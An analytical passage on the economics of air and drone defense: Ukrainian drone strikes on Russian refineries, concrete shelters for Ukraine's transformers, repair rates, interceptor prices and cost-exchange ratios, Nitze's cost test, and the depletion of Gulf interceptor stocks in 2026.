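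The ministry's counts allow an estimate of how many drones would get through even at a high interception rate. If Russia stopped 98 percent of the drones in November, the 15,800 shot down imply that about 320 got through. At 95 percent, about 830 did. The busiest night ended on November 17, when the ministry reported 1,441 drones destroyed. At 98 percent, about 29 would have gotten through that night.

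Refineries are compact and full of fuel, so a small warhead can start a fire that does much more damage than the explosion. The same is true of fuel depots. One at Proletarsk in southern Russia burned for about two weeks after a drone attack in August 2024.

The damage to refining became severe in November 2026. President Trump had announced an energy ceasefire on October 11. Neither side acknowledged agreeing to it, but Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks. Then they resumed almost daily. MarineLink's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on two industry sources, gives these estimates:

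| Measure | Tons of crude a day | Share of total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Total Russian refining capacity | 930,000 | 100% |
| Processed at the end of October | over 700,000 | over 75% |
| Processed around November 18 | about 400,000 | 43% |
| Capacity of the refineries that the attacks disrupted or halted | about 500,000 | 54% |

Russian oil processing had fallen by about 45 percent in under three weeks. The attacks had disrupted 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries, up from nine a week earlier. A week later, Bloomberg reported that refining was at its lowest in more than 20 years, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026). *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, counts 17 refineries targeted over the whole month, with about 60 percent of capacity affected.

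Affected capacity overstates the loss, because a damaged refinery may keep running some of its units. The 45 percent is also measured from an unusually good moment, after refineries had recovered during the October lull. Average processing in November was only 5 to 10 percent below the September and October levels. Russia had therefore been refining well below capacity for months, and the November attacks briefly pushed processing much lower.

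Several of the refineries are close to Moscow, which has the densest air defenses in Russia. Ukraine attacked a refinery in the city on September 20, 2026, and a picture in Murdoch's *Reuters: Ukrainian drone strikes disrupt 30% of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026) shows smoke over the city. The refineries in Ryazan, about 200 km southeast of Moscow, and Yaroslavl, about 250 km northeast, were among those disrupted in November.

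Russia could not solve the problem by buying more of the same batteries. European Russia, where most of the refineries are, covers about 4 million square kilometers. Covering that whole area with batteries that each reach 20 km would take around 3,200 of them, before allowing for overlap. Long-range batteries reach much farther, but their ground radars can't detect a low-flying drone beyond about 50 km.

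The alternative is to defend each site separately. Putting four batteries at each of the 35 major refineries would take 140, a more realistic number. But Ukraine also attacks ports, fuel depots, airfields, bridges and factories, and a battery guarding a refinery can't guard those. Ukraine can also send a whole night's drones at a few sites, so Russia needs enough batteries at each site beforehand.

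### Concrete around transformers

Ukraine also protects its grid by limiting the damage from drones that get through. The government sorts its protective structures into three levels, and Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the transmission grid, has since also begun to bury substations.

| Protection | What it should stop | Cost | Progress and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with rocks or sand) | Fragments and falling debris | Low | In place at 90 facilities in 21 regions |
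| Reinforced concrete around a transformer | A direct hit by a Shahed; missile fragments | Under $3 million each | Almost all have withstood drone hits, some as many as 20 |
| Heavier structures | Direct missile hits | Much higher | Begun at 22 substations, with one or two expected to be finished |
| Underground substations | Drones and many missiles | Tens of millions of dollars each | One complete and another under way by August 2026 |

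Sandbags are quick to install and help protect transformers from fragments, which fly a long way when a weapon lands nearby. A transformer is full of oil and can burn if a fragment pierces it. The concrete shelters also have to stop a Shahed drone flying straight at the transformer. Sheremet reported in *Government: Energy facilities in Ukraine received three levels of protection* that work on the shelters began in March 2023.

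Progress is hard to measure from the official numbers. In November 2023, the reconstruction agency listed concrete protection at 22 substations and for 63 autotransformers, the large transformers that link high-voltage lines. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025) gives the same numbers for January 2025, so they may reflect the plan more than the work done. Former Ukrenergo head Volodymyr Kudrytsky said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025) that more than 70 of the company's 160 to 180 large transformers had shelters by November 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* reports that Ukrenergo had covered over half of them by the end of that year, for about $300 million. That is $3 million to $4 million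 each, near the official price.

Kudrytsky thought that 70 sheltered transformers were enough to supply all or almost all of Ukraine's consumption, because the grid's transformers can together carry two to three times what the country uses. If they are of average size, 70 of the 170 could carry between 0.8 and 1.2 times consumption. This spare capacity lets the defender protect fewer transformers, but only if the sheltered ones are in the right places, because one in western Ukraine can't replace one that feeds Kharkiv.

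The best evidence on how well the shelters work comes from the officials responsible for them. UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection* reported that Denys Shmyhal, the energy minister, told parliament that almost every shelter had withstood Shahed hits and some had withstood missiles. In April 2024, Kubrakov had said that several areas under almost daily attack were getting all their power through sheltered transformers, which had held up under repeated strikes. Neither man said how many shelters had failed, though "almost every" implies that some did. Still, both accounts suggest that the shelters work, and a region that keeps its electricity under daily attack is better evidence than a test.

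Protection against direct missile hits has gone much more slowly. UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun* reports that Shmyhal called it an experiment and said cost and scale would limit it to one or two of the 22 substations where work had started. Burying a substation costs about as much as sheltering ten or more transformers. Funding is also short. Ukrenergo had to restructure $825 million of its bonds, and the European Investment Bank would not confirm to the Kyiv Independent that it would fund underground substations.

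Power stations and refineries are harder to enclose than transformers. A generating hall can be hundreds of meters long, and a refinery's tanks, columns and pipes are spread over several square kilometers. Russian oil companies have instead hung steel nets and built metal cages around tanks and processing units, so that a drone explodes before it reaches them. A net can keep a small warhead a few meters from a tank, but it does little against fragments and can't stop a cruise missile. Russia has published no results for its nets comparable to Ukraine's claims for its shelters. The fall in refining in November suggests the nets have not been enough, though nobody outside the companies knows how much worse the damage would have been without them.

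### How many interceptors a shelter saves

A shelter works like a last layer of defense, so the share of weapons that damage the equipment inside is the share that get past the air defenses multiplied by the share of those that the shelter fails to stop.

In the earlier example, 50 weapons head for one target and interceptors hit 80 percent of the time. Suppose the weapons are Shaheds and the target is a transformer in a shelter that fails on one hit in 20.

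| Defense of the transformer | Interceptors fired | Drones that hit | Hits that do serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shots at each drone, no shelter | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| One shot at each drone, with a shelter | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| No shots, with a shelter | 0 | 50 | 2.5 |

With a shelter, the defenders can use half as many interceptors and still take only a quarter as many damaging hits. The shelter alone prevents nearly as many damaging hits as 100 interceptors. If it costs $3 million and saves 50 interceptors per raid, it pays for itself in one raid when an interceptor costs more than $60,000, or in ten raids when an interceptor costs more than $6,000.

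The failure rate of one in 20 is an assumption, and so is the idea that a shelter is equally likely to fail at each hit. Concrete cracks under repeated hits, so a shelter that withstands 20 over a winter, with repairs in between, might not withstand 20 in one night.

But concrete also needs no radar, so it still works when a software fault or a destroyed radar has disabled all the other defenses. The table doesn't show this advantage.

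Shelters also free interceptors for other sites. Once a transformer can survive a Shahed, a commander can lower its place on the defended asset list and move the missiles guarding it to a power station, which has no comparable protection. Some owners can also defend their own sites, because Ukraine has started letting companies form air defense units against drones. Twenty-seven companies had joined the trial by May 2026, and units of this kind were already working around Kharkiv and Odesa.

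### Repair

The damage a country lives with depends on how fast it repairs as well as on how often it is hit. Over a long campaign, the average number of machines out of service is

losses per month × months needed to replace each one.

Suppose that Russia destroys four large transformers a month and each takes six months to replace. On average, 24 are out of service. If the grid company keeps spares and can install each one in two weeks, the average falls to two. To get the same result without spares, air defense would have to cut losses from four a month to one every three months.

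Large transformers take a long time to replace because manufacturers build them to order. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* reports that replacement takes months. Grid companies can shorten the delay by storing spares away from the substations, using the same design in many places and keeping smaller modular transformers that a truck can deliver. The modular transformers may carry less power than the original, but they restore some service while the replacement is on order.

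Russian refinery output shows roughly how much a pause in attacks helps repair crews. Judging from the November figures, refineries processed an average of about 530,000 to 560,000 tons a day in September and October. By the end of October, after about two weeks of lighter attacks, they were processing over 700,000. Part of the increase probably came from restarting undamaged units that operators had shut down as a precaution. Then 20 days of near-daily strikes cut processing by about 300,000 tons a day, an average drop of 15,000 tons a day for each day of attacks, even though crews were presumably making repairs throughout.

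An attacker who comes back every few days can therefore do more lasting harm than one who sends the same number of drones in a single night, because repair crews never catch up. Repairs can also be dangerous. Welsch records that Russia has repeatedly struck the same place again shortly after the first hit, when rescue workers had arrived. In the Kharkiv region, Russia reportedly launched one or two drones at a time, around the clock, to keep the air raid alerts going. Alerts stop outdoor work and are one reason Ukraine builds its shelters more slowly near the front.

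Spreading generation over many small plants reduces the need for shelters and repairs, because no single hit removes much power. Ukraine has done this only slowly. In May 2026, Kyiv still depended on three large combined heat and power plants for the coming winter, and the small units meant to back them up were in planning.

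## What an interception costs and how to compare it

How many raids it takes for a concrete shelter to pay for itself depends on the price of the interceptors it saves. Published prices for the PAC-3 MSE, the current Patriot interceptor, range from $3.3 million to more than $12 million. The prices of the weapons it shoots down are even less certain.

### What the published prices cover

The lowest figure is the missile's production cost, which Army Recognition's *US Army multiplies PAC-3 MSE missile production by four* puts at $3.33 million for 2026, or $3.87 million with conversion kits, spares and money to strengthen the production line. The U.S. military pays more per missile because a year's procurement budget also covers engineering and management. Dividing the budgets in the Department of War's *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* by the number of missiles gives $4.4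 million to $4.7 million each.

Foreign buyers pay much more, partly because the price usually includes training, spare parts and support. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) announces a possible sale of 730 missiles for $9.0 billion, or $12.3 million each. That figure is a ceiling, and the final price should be lower.

Support packages don't explain the whole difference. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) on the history of an Emirati order lists the major equipment separately from support. In 2019 the Pentagon valued 452 missiles at $2.70 billion, about $6 million each. In March 2026, when the order had grown to 962 missiles, it raised its estimate to $10.96 billion, or $11.4 million each, and gave no reason except "cost increases." Six weeks later it valued 600 more, plus 150 Patriot interceptors of another type and 25 launchers, at $6 billion,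 which is less than $8 million per interceptor.

THAAD prices have a similar gap. Militarnyi's *The Cost of Interception* finds that the 2021 U.S. budget gave a net price of $9.7 million per interceptor, but an average of $14.8 million when the program's other costs are included. Estimates for Israel's Arrow 3 differ by a factor of six. CTech's *Israel needs significantly more Arrow 3 interceptors* put it at about $640,000 in March 2026, Globes' *Israel to step up production of Arrow interceptor missiles* put it at about $2 million two weeks later, and Sapir's *The Calculable Costs of Israel’s Wars* uses roughly $4 million. Only Globes specifies that its figure is a production cost.

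Most analysts estimate that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, but these are rough guesses. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* traces an $80,000 estimate to a British analyst who looked over the parts of one captured drone in 2022, and uses $35,000 in its own calculations. Phenomenal World (2026) calls the usual way of making these estimates unscientific.

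Iran charged Russia far more than that. Leaked documents described in The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* show that Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone and settled for $193,000 on an order of 6,000. The documents also projected a cost of about $48,800 per drone once Russia built them itself. Ukrainian intelligence later put the Russian cost at about $70,000, according to Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K*.

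The years for U.S. purchases in the table are fiscal years, and 2027 is a budget request.

| Weapon | Price each | Kind of price and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type drone | $20,000 to $50,000 | Analysts' estimates, undated | CSIS |
| Shahed-type drone built in Russia | about $70,000 | Intelligence estimate, 2025 | Khomenko |
| Shahed sold to Russia | $193,000 | Export, 2022 | The War Zone |
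| Iranian ballistic missiles | $150,000 to $8 million | Estimates by type, 2025 | Cicurel |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.3 million | Production, 2026 | Army Recognition |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $4.4 million to $4.7 million | U.S. purchase, 2025–2027 | Department of War |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $11.4 million to $12.3 million | Export, early 2026 | Federal Register; Defense Security Cooperation Agency |
| THAAD | $9.7 million | Net price, 2021 | Militarnyi |
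| THAAD | $12.7 million | U.S. purchase, from the 2025 budget | Cicurel |
| THAAD | $13.3 million to $15.4 million | U.S. purchase, 2025–2027 | Department of War |
| SM-3 | $16 million (Block IB), $31 million (Block IIA) | U.S. purchase, 2027 | Department of War |
| Arrow 2 | $1.5 million | Production, April 2026 | Globes |
| Arrow 3 | $2 million | Production, April 2026 | Globes |
| David's Sling | $320,000 | Unspecified, March 2026 | CTech |
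| Iron Dome | about $50,000 | Unspecified, undated | Sapir |

The David's Sling figure is probably too low for a purchase price, since $1 million is a common estimate. The calculations below use $4.5 million for a Patriot interceptor, $35,000 for a Shahed and a single-shot kill probability of 0.8.

### Cost per kill

Dividing the price of one interceptor by the price of one drone gives a cost-exchange ratio only if every shot hits and nothing else costs money. A better starting point is the cost per kill:

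cost per kill = (shots fired × price per shot + aircraft hours + a share of the radars and crews) ÷ weapons destroyed.

The cost-exchange ratio is then the cost per kill divided by the price of the weapon destroyed.

A Patriot missile costs $4.5 million and destroys a Shahed in eight of ten shots, so each kill costs $4.5 million ÷ 0.8 = $5.6 million, and the cost-exchange ratio is 161 to 1. The ratio would be 281 to 1 if the drone cost $20,000 and 29 to 1 at Iran's export price. Firing two Patriots at once at each drone raises the cost per kill to $9.4 million.

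News reports quote this ratio most, but it describes an uncommon shot. CSIS found that U.S. and Gulf forces generally saved their Patriots for missiles. There are reports of exceptions, such as the salvos of eight that astonished a Ukrainian officer. Eight Patriots fired at one drone would cost $36 million. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands U.S. forces in the Middle East, declared that the days of using "high-value defenses to shoot down cheap targets" were over, which implies that such shots had happened before. Neither he nor the Ukrainian officer said how many there had been.

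Even a few such shots can make up most of the total cost. If crews use a Patriot against one drone in 50 and stop the other 49 with equally accurate $50,000 interceptors, the average cost per kill is about $174,000, and the Patriot accounts for nearly two thirds of it.

Missile Matters assumed that defenders would fire an average of 2.5 Patriots at each ballistic missile in 2026. If they fire two interceptors at half the missiles and three at the other half, they destroy 97.6 percent of them at $11.5 million per kill. The cost-exchange ratio depends almost entirely on what the attacking missile cost. The table uses the prices Cicurel gives, and its last row uses the $11.5 million per missile implied by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's estimate that Iran's October 2024 attack cost $2.3 billion.

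| Iranian missile | Estimated price | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Zolfaghar (short range) | $150,000 | 77 to 1 |
| Emad | $250,000 | 46 to 1 |
| Fateh-110 (short range) | $2.1 million | 5.5 to 1 |
| Qiam-1 (short range) | $3.5 million | 3.3 to 1 |
| Ghadr | $5 million | 2.3 to 1 |
| Khorramshahr-4 | $8 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| Average implied by Netanyahu | $11.5 million | 1 to 1 |

The Emad and the Ghadr are both developments of the same older missile, so the twentyfold difference in price probably comes more from how the prices were estimated than from what the missiles cost to make. Netanyahu's figure likely includes fuel and maintenance, as Cicurel points out. Any single cost-exchange ratio for Iranian ballistic missiles depends on which estimate in this table it uses.

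The same problem arose in the June 2025 attack on Al Udeid, where U.S. crews reportedly fired about 30 Patriots at 14 missiles and stopped 13. At Cicurel's figure of $3.7 million per Patriot, the interceptors cost about $111 million, or about $8.5 million per missile stopped. Iran spent between $2.1 million and $49 million, depending on which missiles it fired.

### Aircraft hours and radars

On the night of April 13, 2024, the United States put four fighters on each of three routes that Iranian drones were likely to take toward Israel. Stein, who interviewed U.S. personnel involved, reports in *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* that the twelve jets carried 88 missiles and fired them all within about 20 minutes. A typical sortie lasted four hours.

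If a fighter costs $30,000 an hour to fly, and its missiles cost $500,000 each and hit 80 percent of the time, about 70 kills cost $1.4 million in flying and $44 million in missiles. That is $645,000 per kill, of which flying accounts for only $20,000. The cost-exchange ratio is still 18 to 1, but that is a ninth of the Patriot's.

When few drones come, keeping fighters in the air can cost almost as much as the missiles they fire. Saudi Arabia faced about six drones a day at the start of the 2026 war. Flying four fighters around the clock costs $2.9 million a day, or $480,000 per drone at that rate, before anyone fires. Patrols therefore cost less per kill in a large raid, but the defender can't know beforehand how many drones will come.

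A radar's cost per kill also depends on how many kills it supports. The Department of War wants $2.84 billion in 2027 for twelve of the new 360-degree Patriot radars, along with spares and upgrades, so each radar costs at most $237 million. If a $200 million radar supports 100 kills over its life, it adds $2 million to the cost of each. If Iran destroys the radar in the first week, as it did a THAAD radar in Jordan, the few kills the radar supported become very expensive.

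The price per shot also understates the cost of an interception when the crew needs several shots. Stein reports that operators at Al Tanf, a U.S. garrison in Syria, had to fire both of a launcher's small Coyote interceptors at each drone to have a good enough chance of hitting it. That doubles the cost of each engagement.

### Nitze's test

The best-known cost test for missile defense dates from the Cold War. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set it out in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, a few weeks before nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was then researching defenses against Soviet nuclear missiles. Nitze wanted any such defense to be effective, able to survive an attack and "cost effective at the margin." *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) explains that the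 last condition meant adding defenses had to be cheap enough to leave the Soviets no incentive to add missiles. The next year Nitze included countermeasures, such as decoys, among the attacker's costs.

Reagan made the test official policy that May in the White House directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), which describes it as much more than an economic argument. If a new Soviet missile cost less than the defenses needed to stop it, the Soviets could build more missiles, and the United States would have started an arms race it was bound to lose.

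"At the margin" means that the test applies to the next weapon the attacker adds, which makes it harder to pass than an average would suggest. In the earlier example, a defender facing 100 weapons instead of 50 needed 363 interceptors instead of 150 to keep the same chance of stopping them all. That is 4.3 interceptors for each added weapon, compared with three for each of the first 50. At $4.5 million per interceptor, each added weapon costs the defender $19 million. The defense passes Nitze's test only if that weapon costs the attacker more than $19 million, which is well above even Netanyahu's figure for an Iranian missile.

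A defender who accepts the same leakage rate needs only three more interceptors for each additional attacking weapon, but at $13.5 million they still cost more than the weapon. This comparison excludes radars already in place, but once a battery has no free guidance channels, the next weapon also requires a new radar. Against a Shahed, the added Patriot interceptors cost several hundred times as much as the drone.

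Some officials disliked the test from the start. Fred Ikle, the under secretary of defense for policy, complained that it required proof in advance against countermeasures and attacks "we have only imagined" (Ikle, in *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy*). A White House memorandum published by the Office of the Historian replied that the criteria had protected the program from charges that it was destabilizing, but granted that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had "a limited but legitimate point" about the cost test.

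Costlow, a former Pentagon missile defense official, argues that the test rests on doubtful assumptions: that the attacker knows its cost advantage, wants to use it, has the money to do so and does not already believe that it can get through. He also asks why the Pentagon should apply the test only to missile defense. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, and a missile that could sink it would cost far less, but nobody cancels carriers for that reason alone.

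His comparison with the carrier is fair, but the assumptions hold better in some wars than in others. Russia went from a few hundred long-range drones a month in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2026, the kind of buildup Nitze feared. Expensive interceptors can't fully explain this increase, because Ukraine was stopping more and more of those drones with cheap interceptors. Iran's ballistic missile force shrank in 2026 because the United States and Israel were destroying its launchers, and a favorable cost ratio did not help Iran replace them. Nitze's test is about what an attacker will build over years, so it is of little use for judging a war of a few weeks.

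### The damage a shot prevents

In *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* (CSIS, February 2024), Wes Rumbaugh objects that the cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. Reporters were pointing out at the time that the U.S. Navy had fired $2 million missiles at $2,000 Houthi drones in the Red Sea. The missiles were protecting merchant ships on a route that carried about 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade. A shorter-range interceptor would have been cheaper, but it could have protected only the warship that fired it.

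Using a cheaper weapon can add risk. The destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile with its Phalanx gun, whose rounds probably cost less than the missile. The cost-exchange ratio was excellent, but the missile had come within a mile of the $2 billion ship and its crew.

On March 21, 2026, Israel's David's Sling interceptors failed to stop the missiles that hit Dimona and Arad. By CTech's figures, a David's Sling interceptor cost half as much as an Arrow 3. Israel had been using them partly to conserve Arrows, and officials told CTech that stocks mattered more than price in such decisions. The same system had stopped missiles of that type before, so the choice may have been reasonable. But it saved only a few hundred thousand dollars per shot, or perhaps a million or two at higher estimates, and nearly 200 people were injured. The Modern War Institute article argues more generally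 that where a defender can't tolerate a failure, reliability should come before the price of the shot.

Under the earlier rule, a first shot is worth firing if it could prevent damage worth more than 1.25 times its price. For one Patriot fired at a drone that is certain to hit, that threshold is $5.6 million. If the drone has only an even chance of hitting, the threshold doubles to $11.2 million.

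The largest published estimate of damage prevented comes from June 2025, when Israel's defense ministry claimed that interceptions had saved about $15 billion in property damage. Cicurel puts the cost of the U.S. and Israeli interceptors, including those used to defend Al Udeid, at $1.48 billion to $1.58 billion and concludes that they saved Israel at least $13.4 billion net. The ministry had an interest in a high number, but even if its estimate was nine times too high, the interceptors prevented more damage than they cost.

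The cost estimate is also too low. Cicurel estimates that the defenders of Israel destroyed 201 missiles with 193 interceptors, which is less than one interceptor per missile. He projected the number of interceptors from videos filmed in Amman and notes that he couldn't count those fired by U.S. ships. If the defenders instead fired two interceptors at each of the 258 missiles they engaged, at the same average price, they spent about $3.8 billion, or $19 million per kill. By the ministry's figure, each kill prevented about $75 million in damage. Even at the higher cost, the defense cost less than the damage it prevented, because Israel's cities are expensive to rebuild.

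### Who can afford it

Another objection is that a dollar matters more to a poor attacker than to a rich defender. Cicurel divides each country's spending in June 2025 by its economic output per person and finds that Iran's burden was up to 93 times that of the United States and up to 371 times that of Israel.

The table uses total output in 2024 rather than output per person, because governments buy missiles from the income of the whole country.

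| Country | Spending on missiles or interceptors | Share of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | $1.05 billion to $6.6 billion | 0.24% to 1.5% |
| Israel | $202 million to $303 million | 0.04% to 0.06% |
| United States | $1.28 billion | 0.004% |

Iran still spent the largest share of its output, but the ratio of its share to Israel's falls to between 4 and 40. This range assumes that the United States paid for the THAAD interceptors. If Israel had bought those 92 interceptors itself, it would have spent about 0.25 percent of its output, roughly the same as the low estimate for Iran.

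The U.S. economy is about 67 times the size of Iran's. An interception that costs the U.S. less than 67 times what the incoming weapon cost Iran therefore takes a larger share of Iran's income than of America's. This is true of almost every row of the ballistic missile table, but not of a Patriot fired at a Shahed. Israel's economy is only about a quarter larger than Iran's, so Israel can't rely on its wealth to offset a bad cost ratio.

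### What a successful hit costs the attacker

The cost-exchange ratio is based on what the attacker spends on each weapon it sends, but the attacker's aim is to hit targets. The cost per hit is the price of a weapon divided by the share of weapons that hit. By JINSA's count, Iran used about ten missiles for each hit on a populated area of Israel in June 2025. If two thirds of those missiles were Emads and the rest Ghadrs, each hit cost $18.4 million. If there were equal numbers of each, a hit cost $26.4 million. At the price Netanyahu gave, it cost about $115 million.

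Haaretz reported that some of the other missiles hit military bases. If so, these figures are too high. They also leave out the launchers and factories that Iran lost, which makes them too low. Whether $18 million per hit is cheap depends on the damage, since one hit may shut down a refinery and another may land in an empty street.

The same division shows how much a good defense raises the cost of getting a cheap weapon through. In the UAE, where 6.1 percent of drones got through by March 10, 2026, Iran had to send $570,000 worth of $35,000 Shaheds for each one that did. In Ukraine in November 2026, where nearly 18 percent got through, the figure was about $200,000. Halving the leakage rate doubles this cost to the attacker, a benefit the cost-exchange ratio omits. But $570,000 is only an eighth of the price of a Patriot interceptor, and many of the drones that got through hit nothing of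 value.

### One drone and 50 drones

Suppose a single Shahed drone is heading for a processing unit at a refinery. A hit would cost $200 million in repairs and lost output, and the drone has a 50% chance of hitting if it isn't intercepted. The only defense in range is a Patriot battery, which has time for a second shot if the first misses.

The crew fires 1.2 interceptors on average, at a cost of $5.4 million, and destroys the drone 96 percent of the time. This reduces the expected damage from $100 million to $4 million. The cost-exchange ratio is still 161 to 1 against the defender, but the crew should fire because each dollar spent on interceptors prevents about $18 of damage.

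Now suppose another Shahed comes every night. The crew faces the same choice each time, and firing is always right if that night is considered alone. But each night there is a 2 percent chance that the drone gets past both shots and hits the unit. On average, that happens on the fiftieth night. By then the defenders have spent $270 million on interceptors and the attacker has spent $1.75 million on drones, and the defenders still lose $200 million when the unit is hit. Saving the unit tonight is worth less than it seems if the defender has to save it again tomorrow. The owner would have done far better to spend a small part of the $270 million on a cheaper defense in the first week.

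The totals are much larger for a country. The roughly 2,200 drones that the UAE engaged before the spring ceasefire cost Iran about $77 million. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each would have cost $9.9 billion at the U.S. price and about $25 billion at the Emirati price. It would also have taken more interceptors than the 1,712 in the UAE's entire order, which began in 2019 and had not been fully delivered.

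Rumbaugh accepts that the United States can't "play catch" with every Houthi missile indefinitely. He sees air defenses as a way to gain time to end the threat by other means, so a bad cost ratio is tolerable until then. In the Gulf, the first round of heavy attacks lasted 40 days. Ukraine, by contrast, has been under attack for years, and firing one Patriot interceptor at each long-range drone Russia sent at night in November 2026 would have cost $29 billion.

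## How long interceptor stocks last and how fast they are rebuilt

No amount of money could have bought Ukraine a Patriot interceptor for each of that month's 6,421 drones. Factories build only 600 to 650 of the current model a year for all customers, so that many would have taken about ten years to produce. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS study of how long the United States will need to replace what it fired in the war with Iran, Park writes that "the problem today isn't money; it's time." A defender in a long war has to watch its magazine depth, the number of interceptors it has loaded and in store, as closely as its budget.

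### How many days a stock lasts

The basic calculation is

days of defense = stock ÷ (weapons arriving per day × shots per weapon − daily resupply).

The part in parentheses is how many interceptors the stock loses each day. If resupply keeps up with use, the stock never runs out.

On March 4, 2026, Fabian Hoffmann, the analyst who writes Missile Matters, estimated how much of its interceptor stock the UAE had used. The country had reported 165 ballistic missiles in the war's first two days. At 2.5 interceptors per missile, stopping them took about 410. U.S. Patriot batteries in the country fired some of those, and if Emirati crews fired half, they used about 200. The size of the Emirati stock is secret, but U.S. sales approvals set a ceiling on it, and buyers often take less than the full amount. Hoffmann assumed that the UAE had bought 50 to 100 percent of the approved amount, which would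 put its stock between 500 and 1,000 interceptors. The 200 fired would then be roughly 20 to 40 percent of the stock.

The table shows how long such a stock would last at different rates of attack if Emirati crews fired half the interceptors and there were no resupply.

| Rate of attack | Ballistic missiles per day | Emirati interceptors per day | Days a stock of 500 lasts | Days a stock of 1,000 lasts |
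|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 137 | 171 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of the first two days | 83 | 103 | 5 | 10 |
| Average from March 2 to April 8 | 10 | 12 | 41 | 82 |

The UAE's interceptor stock lasted because the attacks shrank. The UAE counted 137 missiles on the first day, 28 on the second, and 9, 12 and 3 over the next three days. From March 2 until the April 8 ceasefire, the average was just under ten a day.

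Hoffmann expected the Gulf states, except possibly Bahrain, to finish the war without coming close to running out of interceptors, which now looks optimistic. By the ceasefire, the UAE had engaged 537 ballistic missiles. Under Hoffmann's assumptions, its own crews would have fired about 670 interceptors, two thirds of the larger stock and more than all of the smaller one.

New production could have helped little during the fighting. The world produces 600 of the current Patriot interceptor a year, or 1.6 a day. If the UAE had received all of them, a stock of 500 would have lasted about 40 minutes longer at the first day's rate and six days longer at the later rate.

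### Destroying launchers before the interceptors run out

Missile Matters describes the war as a race in which Iran tried to use up the defenders' interceptors before the United States and Israel could destroy its launch vehicles. If launches fall by the same share, q, every day, the total number of missiles fired in the campaign is the first day's launches divided by q. With 137 missiles on the first day, the larger Emirati stock is enough only if launches fall by at least 17 percent a day, and the smaller one only if they fall by at least 34 percent.

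By March 4, Israel's air force said it had destroyed more than 300 Iranian launchers. Cicurel reports that Israeli officials estimated about 300 remained on March 3 and 160 on March 11. If these figures are right, Iran lost about half its launchers in the first four days, or 16 percent a day, and then about 8 percent a day. If each surviving launcher had kept firing at its first-day rate, the UAE would probably have run out of interceptors.

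But missile fire at the UAE fell by 80 percent between the first day and the second, much faster than Iran was losing launchers. Strikes on command posts probably made it harder for Iran to organize large salvos, and surviving crews may have stayed hidden. Iran may also have chosen to save missiles for a long war. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The cause matters to the defender because Iran could reverse a decision to save missiles much faster than it could replace launchers.

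Hunting launchers has usually gone badly. U.S. efforts in the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq had limited results, and Hoffmann thinks Israel's campaign in June 2025 was arguably the first to succeed on a large scale. He credits the success in 2026 to good intelligence on where Iran stored its launchers and which routes they would take, and to many surveillance drones that could circle over Iran almost unopposed.

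Without control of the air, those drones could not have stayed over Iran, and the launchers would have lasted much longer. Hoffmann estimates that if the attacks had continued as in the first two days, they would have severely depleted the Emirati interceptor stock within a few days to a week. After that, only the number of missiles Iran had left would have limited the damage.

Ukraine has had to fight this way because it doesn't control the air over Russia. Russia builds 60 to 70 ballistic missiles in a typical month. Stopping them all at 2.5 interceptors each would take 1,800 to 2,100 interceptors a year, about three times the world's current output of the latest Patriot missile. *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (Myre and Bowman, 2026) similarly reports that Russia and Iran were firing missiles far faster than factories could build Patriots.

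### What the defenders used

In the twelve-day war of June 2025, U.S. forces reportedly fired over 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s to help defend Israel, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. Those SM-3s and the 12 fired in October 2024 equaled nearly a fifth of all the SM-3s the United States expected to have received by the end of 2025.

The THAAD losses were more serious. The United States had received 534 interceptors, and its eight batteries hold 384 when fully loaded, which left a reserve of 150. In twelve days of war in one region, two batteries fired 150 interceptors. They can fire 96 before they need reloading, so the other 54 came from the reserve. Refilling both batteries afterward would have used the remaining 96 and emptied the reserve.

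In 2026 the Gulf states also used their own stocks. Cicurel estimates that by late March Bahrain may have used 87 percent of its Patriot stock, the UAE and Kuwait 75 percent each, and Qatar 40 percent. Saudi Arabia had used only about 10 percent of its various interceptors. These estimates are rough because they depend on guesses about each country's prewar stock and on how many of the interceptions U.S. crews made.

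JINSA (2026), published on March 26, estimated that Bahrain's remaining interceptors would last about four more days and the UAE's about nine at the average rate of use since the war began. At the slower rate of late March, the UAE's would last about two weeks. The ceasefire came 13 days after publication.

A combined total for the Gulf's interceptor stocks would hide shortages in individual countries. Bahrain could have run out while most of Saudi Arabia's interceptors sat unused a few hundred kilometers away.

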